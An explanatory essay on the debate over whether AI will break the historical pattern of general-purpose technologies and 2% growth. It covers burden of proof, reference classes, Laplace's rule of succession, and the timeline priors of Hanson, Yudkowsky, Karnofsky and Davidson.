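# Burden of proof in the debate over whether AI will break the pattern of past general-purpose technologies

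## What the dispute is about

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Each took decades to change the economy, and even so, growth in the leading economies has stayed close to 2% per person a year for well over a century. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence will follow this pattern or break it. They also disagree about what a reasonable person should expect of AI before looking at any evidence specific to it (the default), and how much evidence it should take to change that expectation (part of what they mean by the burden of proof).

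The definition of a general-purpose technology goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. It lists three features: many sectors use the technology, it can keep getting better and cheaper for a long time, and it makes invention profitable in the sectors that use it. Those sectors' new products then enlarge the market for the original technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it further. Electricity has all three features. Motors and lamps went into nearly every workplace, generation became cheaper, and users of electric power came up with arc furnaces for scrap steel and with hydrogen made by electrolysis. A better bread oven, an example from Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), doesn't qualify because it helps only bakers.

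### How economists count growth

Output growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. Total output also rises when more people work, so long-run comparisons usually use output per person. At 2% a year, output per person doubles in about 35 years. The most dramatic forecasts for AI are of explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, world output would double in less than three years.

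Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) that output in private business outside farming rose 2.6% in 2025 and hours worked rose 0.4%, so labour productivity rose 2.2%.

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Of the 2.2% rise in labour productivity, BLS attributes about 0.9 points to more capital per hour (machines, buildings, software), 0.4 to a more skilled and experienced workforce, and 0.8 to total factor productivity. These do not add up exactly because of rounding. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Productivity Growth* (2025) that because total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, it includes any errors in measuring capital or labour. It also fluctuates, and was 1.5% in 2024.

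The choice of measure matters a lot for AI. When a company buys servers, it adds capital, which tends to raise output per hour but does not by itself raise total factor productivity. Based on the 2025 figures, a forecast that AI will "double productivity growth" would mean an extra 0.8 percentage points a year on one measure and 2.2 on the other.

### Three things "unprecedented" can mean

People who call AI unprecedented may mean that growth will leave its historical range, or that firms and households will adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Or they may mean that AI is a different kind of technology, because it replaces human thinking where steam replaced muscle, or because it can invent. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false, but people often switch between them mid-argument. For example, someone might start with how quickly people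 began using chatbots and end with a claim about the growth rate in 2035.

Based on the experience with computers, Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, but does not expect spectacular growth to follow. These expectations are consistent because faster adoption brings a fixed gain sooner without making it larger. Analysts at Goldman Sachs have forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) will eventually raise US labour productivity by 15%. Spread evenly over thirty years, that gain would add a little under half a percentage point to annual growth. Over ten years, it would add about 1.4 points. If the whole gain came in a single year, faster than any technology has ever spread, and hours worked were unchanged, growth would be about 17% that year, still well short of explosive, and would then return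 to its previous rate.

AI could also differ in kind from earlier technologies without the difference showing up in growth. Kishtainy argues that even if machines reached the point of improving and inventing themselves, productivity growth would not have to become unbounded, because much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and calm toddlers before it took over completely. The economist William Nordhaus devised empirical tests for whether an economy is approaching such a point and found most of the conditions far from met. Cost is another obstacle. A machine that could do everything a human researcher does would be new in history, but hardly any firm would buy it at ten times the researcher's salary.

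Growth can also leave its range without either of the others, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Britain escaped the near-stagnation of earlier centuries, yet the period's best-known technology, steam power, did the work of muscles and was slow to have much effect. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. Something similar could happen again without a thinking machine. If output per person grew 6% a year for forty years, it would end up between four and five times higher than under the 2% trend. A source of nearly free energy, adopted no faster than electricity was, might conceivably produce a gain that large.

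Even among familiar general-purpose technologies, breadth of use and novelty do not always go together. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared how the US economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. They found that electricity was more broadly adopted, while information technology seemed more "revolutionary" as technology.

The claims are still related. Those who expect explosive growth mostly do so because they think AI is different in kind. They argue that if software can do a researcher's job, the supply of researchers can grow as fast as the supply of computers. That may be right, but the inference has several steps, and someone who accepts that AI is different in kind can still reject any of the later ones.

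### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

One way to narrow the question is to ask what type of invention AI resembles. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and two other economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board sort inventions by how long they keep raising productivity growth.

The light bulb stands for a one-time gain. As workplaces installed electric lighting, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour grew faster. Once nearly every workplace had electric lighting, the gain remained but growth returned to its old rate.

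The paper's example of a general-purpose technology is the dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity. Factories had previously run their machines from a central source of power through a system of belts. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, which was one light-bulb effect. Because wires can go anywhere, factory owners could then rearrange the whole building around the work, which brought another gain, and other inventions brought more. The paper describes the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. These effects and the falling price of the core technology keep raising the level that productivity is heading toward, so the period of faster growth lasts longer.

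The microscope represents what economists call an invention of a method of invention. It makes research cheaper or more effective, so it contributes through the discoveries researchers make with it. Of the three types, this one most plausibly has a sustained effect on the growth rate.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, though their evidence is uneven. They find continuing improvement the easiest mark to establish. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. The evidence for further inventions, such as AI agents and new interfaces for robots, is somewhat weaker. Wide adoption was the hardest mark to argue for, since only about 9% of US firms reported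 using AI to produce goods or services. That share had risen to roughly 17% by March 2026, according to their update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026).

The four economists' case for the microscope rests mostly on signs that researchers use generative AI. In usage data that the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, scientists made about seven times as many requests as their share of employment would predict. But tasks belonging to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests, and use alone doesn't show that discovery has sped up. Early drafts of the paper cited a study that purported to show AI speeding up research on new materials. After the study's own university questioned it, the economists noted that credible evidence of such an effect was still needed. Their wording has since become a little more careful. In 2025 they found "substantial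 evidence" that generative AI belongs to both types, and in the abstract of the 2026 update they call the evidence "suggestive".

If Baily and colleagues are right that AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves invention, that would settle less than one might think. Printing, computers and the internet appear, in slightly different words, on their lists of both kinds of technology, so the combination has precedents. Computers and the internet spread through the economy without taking US growth far from 2%. The optimists Baily and colleagues describe hope for a productivity boom like that of the late 1990s, which would be welcome but still within the historical range. Baily and colleagues themselves forecast a "noteworthy" rise in the level of labour productivity, with a wide range of possible sizes and dates.

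They caution against reading the default as "what happens if AI does nothing", because the recent growth rate already includes the gains from computers, the internet and earlier forms of machine learning. If those gains are fading, generative AI has to replace them just to keep growth where it is. On this view, steady growth has depended on each new technology adding its own gains, so AI might be as important as the computer without changing the growth rate.

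People who expect AI to break the pattern will point to a gap in the scheme. All three types are tools that make people more productive, such as a microscope, which still needs someone to look through it. None of them covers a machine that also takes over the observer's job. The four economists reply that generative AI can matter a great deal without ever matching people at every task, which is true but doesn't address this gap.

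### Two meanings of "burden of proof"

In court, "burden of proof" covers two rules. One determines which side must make its case, and therefore loses if nobody brings evidence. The other determines how strong that case must be. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil trials require only that the claim be more likely true than not. Writers on AI use the phrase in both senses, often without saying which they mean.

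The usual view is that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a departure from the historical record. Others reply that "AI is like steam and electricity" is also a claim, and that whoever makes it must justify the comparison. When evidence is thin, the choice of who bears the burden can decide the argument. Baily and colleagues considered both optimists who expected a boom and sceptics who thought the claims for AI overstated. They treated neither view as the default, writing that it was too early to adopt either with confidence.

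People who agree on which side bears the burden of proof can still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Two forecasters can both take 2% growth as the default and accept that anyone predicting a break must argue for it. But if one initially gives explosive growth a one in ten chance and the other one in a thousand, a finding that persuades the first may barely change the second's view. How much evidence is enough also depends on what the forecast is for. A treasury planning next year's revenue wants the most likely figure, while an official responsible for preventing disasters may reasonably act on a 5% chance. Evidence that AI is new in one respect also does not establish that it is new in another. A survey showing that most firms use AI supports the claim about adoption but does little to support the claim about growth.

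Governments have to choose a growth rate for their budgets before the dispute is settled. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, expects output to grow 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). It attributes 0.1 percentage points of that to AI, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The administration expects growth of 3.0%, which after ten years would make the economy about 12% larger than under CBO's forecast. Stabilizing the federal debt through growth alone would take 5% to 6% a year, which CBO's director thinks implausible, as Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. Anyone who expects explosive growth would have to consider that rate low. The administration also relies heavily on an expected productivity boost from AI in its demands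 for lower interest rates, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). For lawmakers, the dispute mainly affects when to make rules. If AI spreads over decades, they can watch what it does to jobs, tax revenue and safety and amend the rules as they learn. If it breaks the pattern within a few years, they would need rules in place before they have the evidence, but if they act on that expectation and it turns out to be wrong, they will have imposed real costs for no benefit.

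## Choosing the past cases to compare AI with

Forecasters usually set the default for AI by picking a set of earlier events, counting how often growth left its usual range, and applying that frequency to AI. Such a set is called a reference class, and any event belongs to many. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners, which all have different death rates. Narrowing the class to men who fit all three descriptions may leave too few on record for their death rate to mean much. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every major account of what probability is, including those that treat a probability as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling a probability a judgement.

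According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), purely statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across a large number of cases, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. A hospital can check thousands of patients to see which grouping predicts best. Nobody can do that for AI's effect on the growth rate, because there is only one case to observe.

### The classes in use

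The most common comparison is with past general-purpose technologies. The economist Robin Hanson argues for it in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" means general-purpose technology. Hanson recalls that in the late 1990s many people said the internet had created a new economy in which the old rules no longer held. Other economists answered that steam, electricity and personal computers had taken decades to have a large effect, because firms first had to reorganise their work and build complementary equipment. Hanson thinks those economists were basically right and expects AI to take decades too. He counts an effect as large if it is noticeable in figures for output growth or for the share of people in the workforce. Millions of people paying about $10 a month for a chatbot is far too small an effect to count.

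Hanson adds that he isn't following the technical details closely and doesn't need to. Reference classes are appealing because they let people skip such details, but the details are hard to ignore once someone objects. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, expects generative AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that creating economic value with AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried have found it hard. He may well be right, but his reply is an argument about AI that the history of steam doesn't settle.

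Ramani and Wang (2023), a journalist at *The Economist* and a research engineer at Google DeepMind, use the same class of technologies to argue for a standard of evidence in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They write that steam, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet changed the world, yet trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. They argue that only strong evidence should make anyone expect something hugely different from AI. Some people answer that AI is special because it is so general. Ramani and Wang reply that the steam engine was general too, and that a nineteenth-century industrialist who saw what coal could do might also have imagined the end of history. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on much the same class when they call AI a "normal technology".

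Ramani and Wang concede that growth can accelerate, since it was once much closer to zero, but they give this point too little weight. Someone applying their rule in 1750 would have seen centuries of near-stagnation and asked for strong evidence of a change. Hardly any existed, so they would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

Besides comparing technologies, sceptics ask how often people who announced a new era turned out to be right. Hanson counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together. The first three booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon. AI research also has a record of missed dates. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who studied the record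 of AI predictions, give as examples Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that a machine would pass his test by 2000, and a forecast made in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade. Ramani and Wang cite a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due by the time of the review were wrong.

Many of these forecasts were wrong only about the date. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and language models have passed versions of Turing's test. The record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to think that the predicted technology will never arrive. Sceptics have also been wrong. Ramani and Wang quoted an industry analysis that called another tenfold increase in the computing power used to train AI models "not practical", and developers have since exceeded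 that increase.

Hanson himself once used a set of past cases that supports the opposite conclusion. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he described history as long stretches of steady growth interrupted by perhaps four sudden shifts to a much faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He judged from the spacing of these shifts that another was perhaps overdue, and he expected it to leave the economy doubling every week to every month. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published the same year in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he named machine intelligence at or above the human level as a likely trigger.

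Hanson's two positions are compatible. The later post is about the AI of the current boom, and in it he still expects transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) to arrive eventually. So the right class of past cases depends partly on what "AI" refers to. A chatbot that helps an accountant is a lot like a personal computer, but it is much less clear that the comparison holds for a machine that can do the accountant's whole job and everyone else's.

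Such a machine suggests another class of past cases, the arrival of a new kind of worker or mind. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that if he had to pick a class for AI that improves itself, its other members would be the origin of life and the point at which human design split from evolution. That class would imply that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking absurdly cautious. Yudkowsky did not put much trust in this comparison and offered it mainly to show how easily anyone can produce one.

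### What a short list of cases can show

Suppose everyone agrees on a class, and none of its members broke the pattern. The chance of a break is still not zero, because the list may simply be too short to contain one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation:

probability that the next case is a break = (breaks + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any cases are examined, every break rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of seeing no breaks in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is very small when *p* is high, so a record with no breaks counts heavily against high rates. The average of *p* over all possible rates, with each rate weighted by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 1/(*n* + 2). In effect, the rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one break and one non-break.

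If none of steam, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers counts as a break, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 1/7 chance of being one, or about 14%. With 24 past technologies and no breaks, the chance is 1/26, just under 4%. Much of that gap can come from how finely someone divides the same history. Counting railways, steamships, cars and aircraft separately makes the evidence for the pattern look stronger than counting "powered transport" once.

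With so few cases, the imaginary break also does a great deal of the work. For an empty list the rule gives 1/2, and hardly anyone would give a technology they knew nothing about an even chance of transforming world growth. The rule gives no date either. It estimates the chance that the next technology on the list will be a break, whenever that break might come. (Forecasters also apply it to years of AI research, which produces quite different numbers.)

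The figure of 24 comes from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* (2005), a history of the technologies that have reshaped the West over the past 10,000 years. Their list begins with the domestication of plants and of animals and ends with biotechnology and nanotechnology. Domestication brought about the agricultural revolution, and people most often credit the Industrial Revolution to two other entries, the steam engine and the factory system. The list therefore includes the likely causes of the two largest economic breaks since humans began to farm, even though it seems to offer a record without any breaks. Counting one break for each revolution gives 3/26, or about 12%. Counting all four technologies gives 5/26, or about 19%.

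| Class | Cases | Breaks | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity, computers | 3 | 0 | 1/5 (20%) |
| The same, plus railways and the internal combustion engine | 5 | 0 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Lipsey and colleagues' list, no breaks counted | 24 | 0 | 1/26 (4%) |
| The same list, one break for each revolution | 24 | 2 | 3/26 (12%) |
| The same list, four technologies counted as breaks | 24 | 4 | 5/26 (19%) |
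| Yudkowsky's class: origin of life, human design | 2 | 2 | 3/4 (75%) |

The 75% in the last row is very weak evidence. Yudkowsky's two cases were chosen because they were enormous changes, so the class could not have contained a failure. The same is true of Hanson's four growth shifts. A list of only breaks may help us describe a break or estimate how far apart breaks are, but we can't use it to tell how often a candidate becomes one.

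A sceptic can still argue that none of the 24 technologies broke the pattern of past growth, and *Economic Transformations* provides an argument for this. According to a review by the economic historian Mokyr (2006), the book denies that general-purpose technologies drove the Industrial Revolution and treats steam as a relatively minor factor in it between 1760 and 1830. On this account, growth did break from its past, but for other reasons, such as the rise of modern science. However, if the largest break of modern times came from outside the class of general-purpose technologies, the record of that class is little guide to how likely another break is. It is also unclear whether AI that could do research would belong in that class with steam or among the other causes of growth, with modern science.

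The count of past breaks is also zero if a break requires explosive growth, because no technology on the list has produced it, however farming is classified. But by that standard the Industrial Revolution was not a break either. It was remarkable because growth rose so far above its earlier rate, and a fixed threshold does not measure that increase.

Scholars disagree about which past technologies count as general-purpose. Some recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr asks why ships count and screws do not, since nearly every machine needs screws. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018) answer in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, whereas screws have them. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) reject that requirement in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*.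 They point out that everyone accepts electricity as a general-purpose technology, even though it competed with gas for household customers in the 1930s.

Some definitions assume the large economic effect that the comparison is meant to test. Jovanovic and Rousseau apply the term general-purpose technology only to methods important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". This excludes anything that spread everywhere without disturbing the wider economy, such as the laser, which is Bekar and colleagues' example. Hospitals, shops and astronomers use lasers, but lasers fitted so well into existing ways of working that no upheaval followed. Bekar and colleagues therefore define the class by technical features and leave the effect on growth as something to find out. Anyone estimating the chance that AI will break the pattern needs a definition of this kind.

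The choice of past cases still depends on hindsight. By their account, the computer clearly did not qualify as a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, while hydrogen fuel cells looked promising but never became efficient enough to spread. A list of technologies that qualified leaves out failed candidates like fuel cells, and adding AI to it is partly a forecast that AI will qualify too.

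### When a comparison class is worth using

Hanson and Yudkowsky have been arguing since at least 2005 about whether AI has a usable reference class. In the terms they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, taking an inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan and its obstacles, while taking an outside view means forecasting from the statistics of similar cases. For everyday tasks, experiments favour the outside view. In one that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished that one day before the deadline too.

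In an email exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky argued that no past situation is similar enough to AI for an outside view to work, because the method needs data close to repeated draws from a single source. He called anything looser analogy, and said people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He proposed collecting the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then checking how often the event occurred and how long it took.

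Yudkowsky thought Hanson's proposal illustrated the problem, because Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would contain when he suggested it. Yudkowsky asked why it shouldn't instead contain all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the relevant cases, so whoever compiles them has to decide what counts, and is likely to remember successes or failures depending on which side they favour. Yudkowsky reserved the term "outside view" for situations where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing.

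Yudkowsky's 2010 essay compares past cases to balls drawn from a barrel. The students' past essays and their next one come from the same barrel, with much the same forces at work each time, but farming and self-improving AI do not. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character compares Kahneman's cases to flips of a single coin. Yudkowsky calls trading rival classes of past cases "reference class tennis" and complains that the winner becomes clear only afterwards. If one AI project races ahead of everyone, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole world economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming, and if nothing much happens, that it resembled failed prophecies of the apocalypse.

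Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a statistic. He saw inside and outside views as points on a continuum. He argued that every forecast uses abstractions and that "intelligence" and "self-improvement" are abstractions too, so one should ask how well forecasters have done when relying on such concepts. Yudkowsky proposed instead to describe the underlying events without their labels and see how much one could learn about AI from them. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

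Yudkowsky is right that the psychological evidence does not carry over, because experiments on essay deadlines do not show that farming is a good guide to AI. But Hanson's question about track records also applies to the method Yudkowsky prefers, which is to reason from causes to weak, vague predictions. Such predictions are hard to score, and without a score nobody can tell whether the method does better than a poor reference class.

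### Is "AI is different" a bad kind of argument?

*But AI is Different* (AgentMa, May 2026) makes a proposal close to Hanson's and attacks the habit of setting history aside. The essay is about claims that AI threatens human survival, but its reasoning applies equally to growth. AgentMa writes that whenever a sceptic cites a historical frequency, the reply is that future AI will be too extreme for it to apply. If the sceptic points to a bottleneck, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round it. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, people can claim it differs from past cases in whatever way their argument requires. No observation could count against such a premise, and AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

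AgentMa also holds that arguments of this type have a poor forecasting record. The essay cites a passage by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the factions of the Russian Revolution, who debated laws of development and the role of the working class but overlooked dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange and entrepreneurship, which mattered far more for the economy. AgentMa adds that predicting an unprecedented system by deduction should be harder than explaining the past, and scholars still disagree about how much the internet added to output and what ended slavery, despite having full archives.

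This is weaker evidence than a track record, because AgentMa gives no count of such arguments and no success rate. Yudkowsky's 2005 objection applies in full, since whoever compiles the list will have a result in mind. The list would also have to include successes. In 1939, physicists warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make possible a bomb far more powerful than any before it. They were right, though they could cite only a mechanism and no earlier case. Even a poor record doesn't reduce the probability to zero. Laplace's rule, applied to the 27 failed self-driving forecasts, still gives the next one a 1 in 29 chance of coming true.

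The point about explaining the past also applies to the default, because if economists can't agree on how much the internet added to output, the historical record behind the default is uncertain. The charge that no evidence could count against the premise is stronger, but it applies to particular people rather than to the claim itself. Someone can answer it by stating in advance which growth figures or failures of AI would change their mind.

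A reader, Vivek S, replied to AgentMa that the history of other technologies is a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all the mental work people do. Electricity, television and the telephone did not do that, he argued, but there was never a clear way they could have, and with AI there is. He conceded that conceptual reasoning also has flaws and that no approach is especially good.

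### What a good class needs

Vivek S's division in effect asks whether past cases share a causal mechanism with AI. Past technologies spread slowly because firms had to retrain staff, replace equipment and redesign their work. Firms that adopt AI face many of the same tasks, so general-purpose technologies are a sensible comparison class for predicting the speed of adoption. The case for explosive growth depends on a different mechanism, in which machines take over research and then improve themselves. Steam and electricity lacked this mechanism, so their failure to produce explosive growth is weaker evidence about a technology that has it. It is still some evidence, because the obstacles that held back earlier inventions may also hold back AI. Even for adoption, the comparison has limits. Cave and colleagues, who studied past technologies to learn about 5G mobile networks, warn that the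 order of historical events doesn't establish what caused what, and that a new technology need not follow the same sequence.

A class also needs enough independent cases, and the length of the list can overstate how many it has. Electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. Bekar and colleagues regard such interactions as a main reason to study many general-purpose technologies together. But they complicate forecasting, because Laplace's rule treats each case as an independent trial. If the 24 technologies amount to only eight independent trials, and none broke the pattern, the rule gives AI a 1/10 chance of breaking it rather than 1/26. Splitting the list further would not add independent trials, and widening the class usually brings in cases that share less of the mechanism.

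Finally, the forecaster should choose the class before knowing the answer it will give. *Multitudinous outside views* uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show how hard this is. In retrospect, the best comparison was with diseases whose spread depends on control measures. An index built on earlier data predicted the American response poorly because it ignored political failure. The essay finds nothing in this that would have helped anyone choose beforehand, and it raises the same doubt about AI's effects over the next decade.

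Publication dates offer a partial check on whether the past cases were picked to suit a conclusion about AI. Lipsey and colleagues published their list in 2005, and Hanson published his growth shifts no later than 2008, so neither list was drawn up to win an argument about chatbots. But people are choosing between the two lists now, when they can see which answer each supports. A forecaster who wants to use both can at least decide how much weight to give each before working out what they imply.

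## Turning a record of past failures into a starting probability

Many people dismiss forecasts of transformative AI as too wild before comparing any past cases. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to explain this reaction in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). One of his examples is a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. A listener may doubt this without finding a specific flaw in the plan, because there are huge numbers of startups and hardly any become Google. He argues that "that's too wild" usually means that some simple view of the matter, perhaps oversimplified but still relevant, makes the claim look very unlikely.

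Once someone has spelled out the simple view, it gives a prior, the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering the evidence in question. The founder then has to show what makes this startup different from the rest, and the lower the prior, the heavier that burden of proof. Karnofsky goes through several such views of AI, including the steadiness of economic growth and the history of AI hype, and asks what each implies. Two of them lead to a number by fairly simple arithmetic: that few centuries can be the most important in history, and that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success.

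He wanted to defend bold forecasts that gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He mainly meant systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

### The "most important century"

Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century, depending on how "most important" is defined. He starts from the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. He then gives chances of at least 50% each that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events and that whatever replaced them could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the first two figures gives one in three, and including the third gives one in six.

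The objection is that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future lasts as long as the past, the total is between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts billions of years, as in Karnofsky's own scenario, there would be tens of millions of centuries, and the chance would fall below 1 in 10 million.

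The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), though about people instead of centuries. He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, a reply to his paper, identifies two arguments in it. One is that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers, which makes it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. The other is inductive. People have gained knowledge and opportunities over time, so we should expect later people to have more influence than we do. MacAskill concluded, as quoted in *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* (2020), that if a chain of reasoning leads us to think we live at the most influential time ever, it is more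 likely that the reasoning has gone wrong than that we do.

The weak point is the assumption that our century is a random sample, because we know something about our place in the sequence. Karnofsky replies that if humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the very earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that our time matters unusually much. Buck makes the same point in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*. Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to expect humanity to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to assign a 10% chance to this happening within the next 100. Either way, the average chance per century is about 1 in 1,000. That is at least 10,000 times his lowest figure but still 150 to 300 times lower than his claim requires, and he accepts that a burden of proof remains.

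He also points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it cannot keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, MacAskill seems sympathetic to this kind of argument but thinks it shows only that the most important time might fall in the next few thousand years. That would be a large concession, because if the most important century were certain to fall within the next 3,000 years, the average chance for each of those thirty centuries would be about 3%.

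Sampling arguments can also support the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied one to people interested in when advanced AI will arrive. If their number keeps doubling until then, about half of them live during the last doubling, so a random member of the group should expect to live close to the arrival of advanced AI. MacAskill samples from all observers, while the commenter samples only from people who ask this question. Choosing between these groups is another form of the reference class problem, and neither choice is obviously right.

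None of this bears directly on whether AI will change the economy, because growth could leave its historical range in a century that isn't the most important of all. The low prior counts against transformative AI only for someone who also accepts Karnofsky's later steps, which imply at least a one in four chance that transformative AI leads to the galaxy-wide civilisation. If that person also insists on a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is the most important century, they have to put the chance of transformative AI this century at 0.4% or less. But they could instead reject the one in four estimate, which seems easier to give up because it concerns what happens long after any change in growth.

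### The chance of success after many failures

The record of AI research gives a more relevant prior. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021), Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year this person hears how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has yet achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

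Laplace's rule can count each year as a trial, as it did each past technology. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over the next sixteen. Davidson thinks the rule's 50% starting point makes these estimates much too high. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, and counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 99%. He therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, *f*.

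To see how this works, let *p* be the unknown chance of success in any one year, which the model treats as constant. Instead of weighting all values of *p* equally, as Laplace's rule does, Davidson's preferred version gives small values more weight, in proportion to

(1 − *p*)^(1/*f* − 2)

The average of *p* under this weighting is *f*. (If *f* is 1/2, the exponent is zero and the result is Laplace's rule.) Each failed year multiplies the weight on each value of *p* by 1 − *p*, the chance of failing if that value is correct. After *n* failed years the exponent has therefore grown to *n* + 1/*f* − 2. This is the same expression as before, with *n* + 1/*f* in place of 1/*f*, so the new average is

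chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300. After 65 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/365. For a period of fifteen years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure: 364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 364/379, so the chance of success is 15/379, or just under 4%. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

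*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Davidson himself uses 64 failed years and sixteen to come, which gives 4.2%.

In this example, 65 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. Someone who chose an *f* of 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of taking about three centuries or more, so they would learn little from 65 years without success.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

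Davidson takes *f* from reference classes, so a forecaster who uses his formula still has to choose past cases. He considers technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build the most informative class. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within fifty years, gives an *f* of about 1/50.

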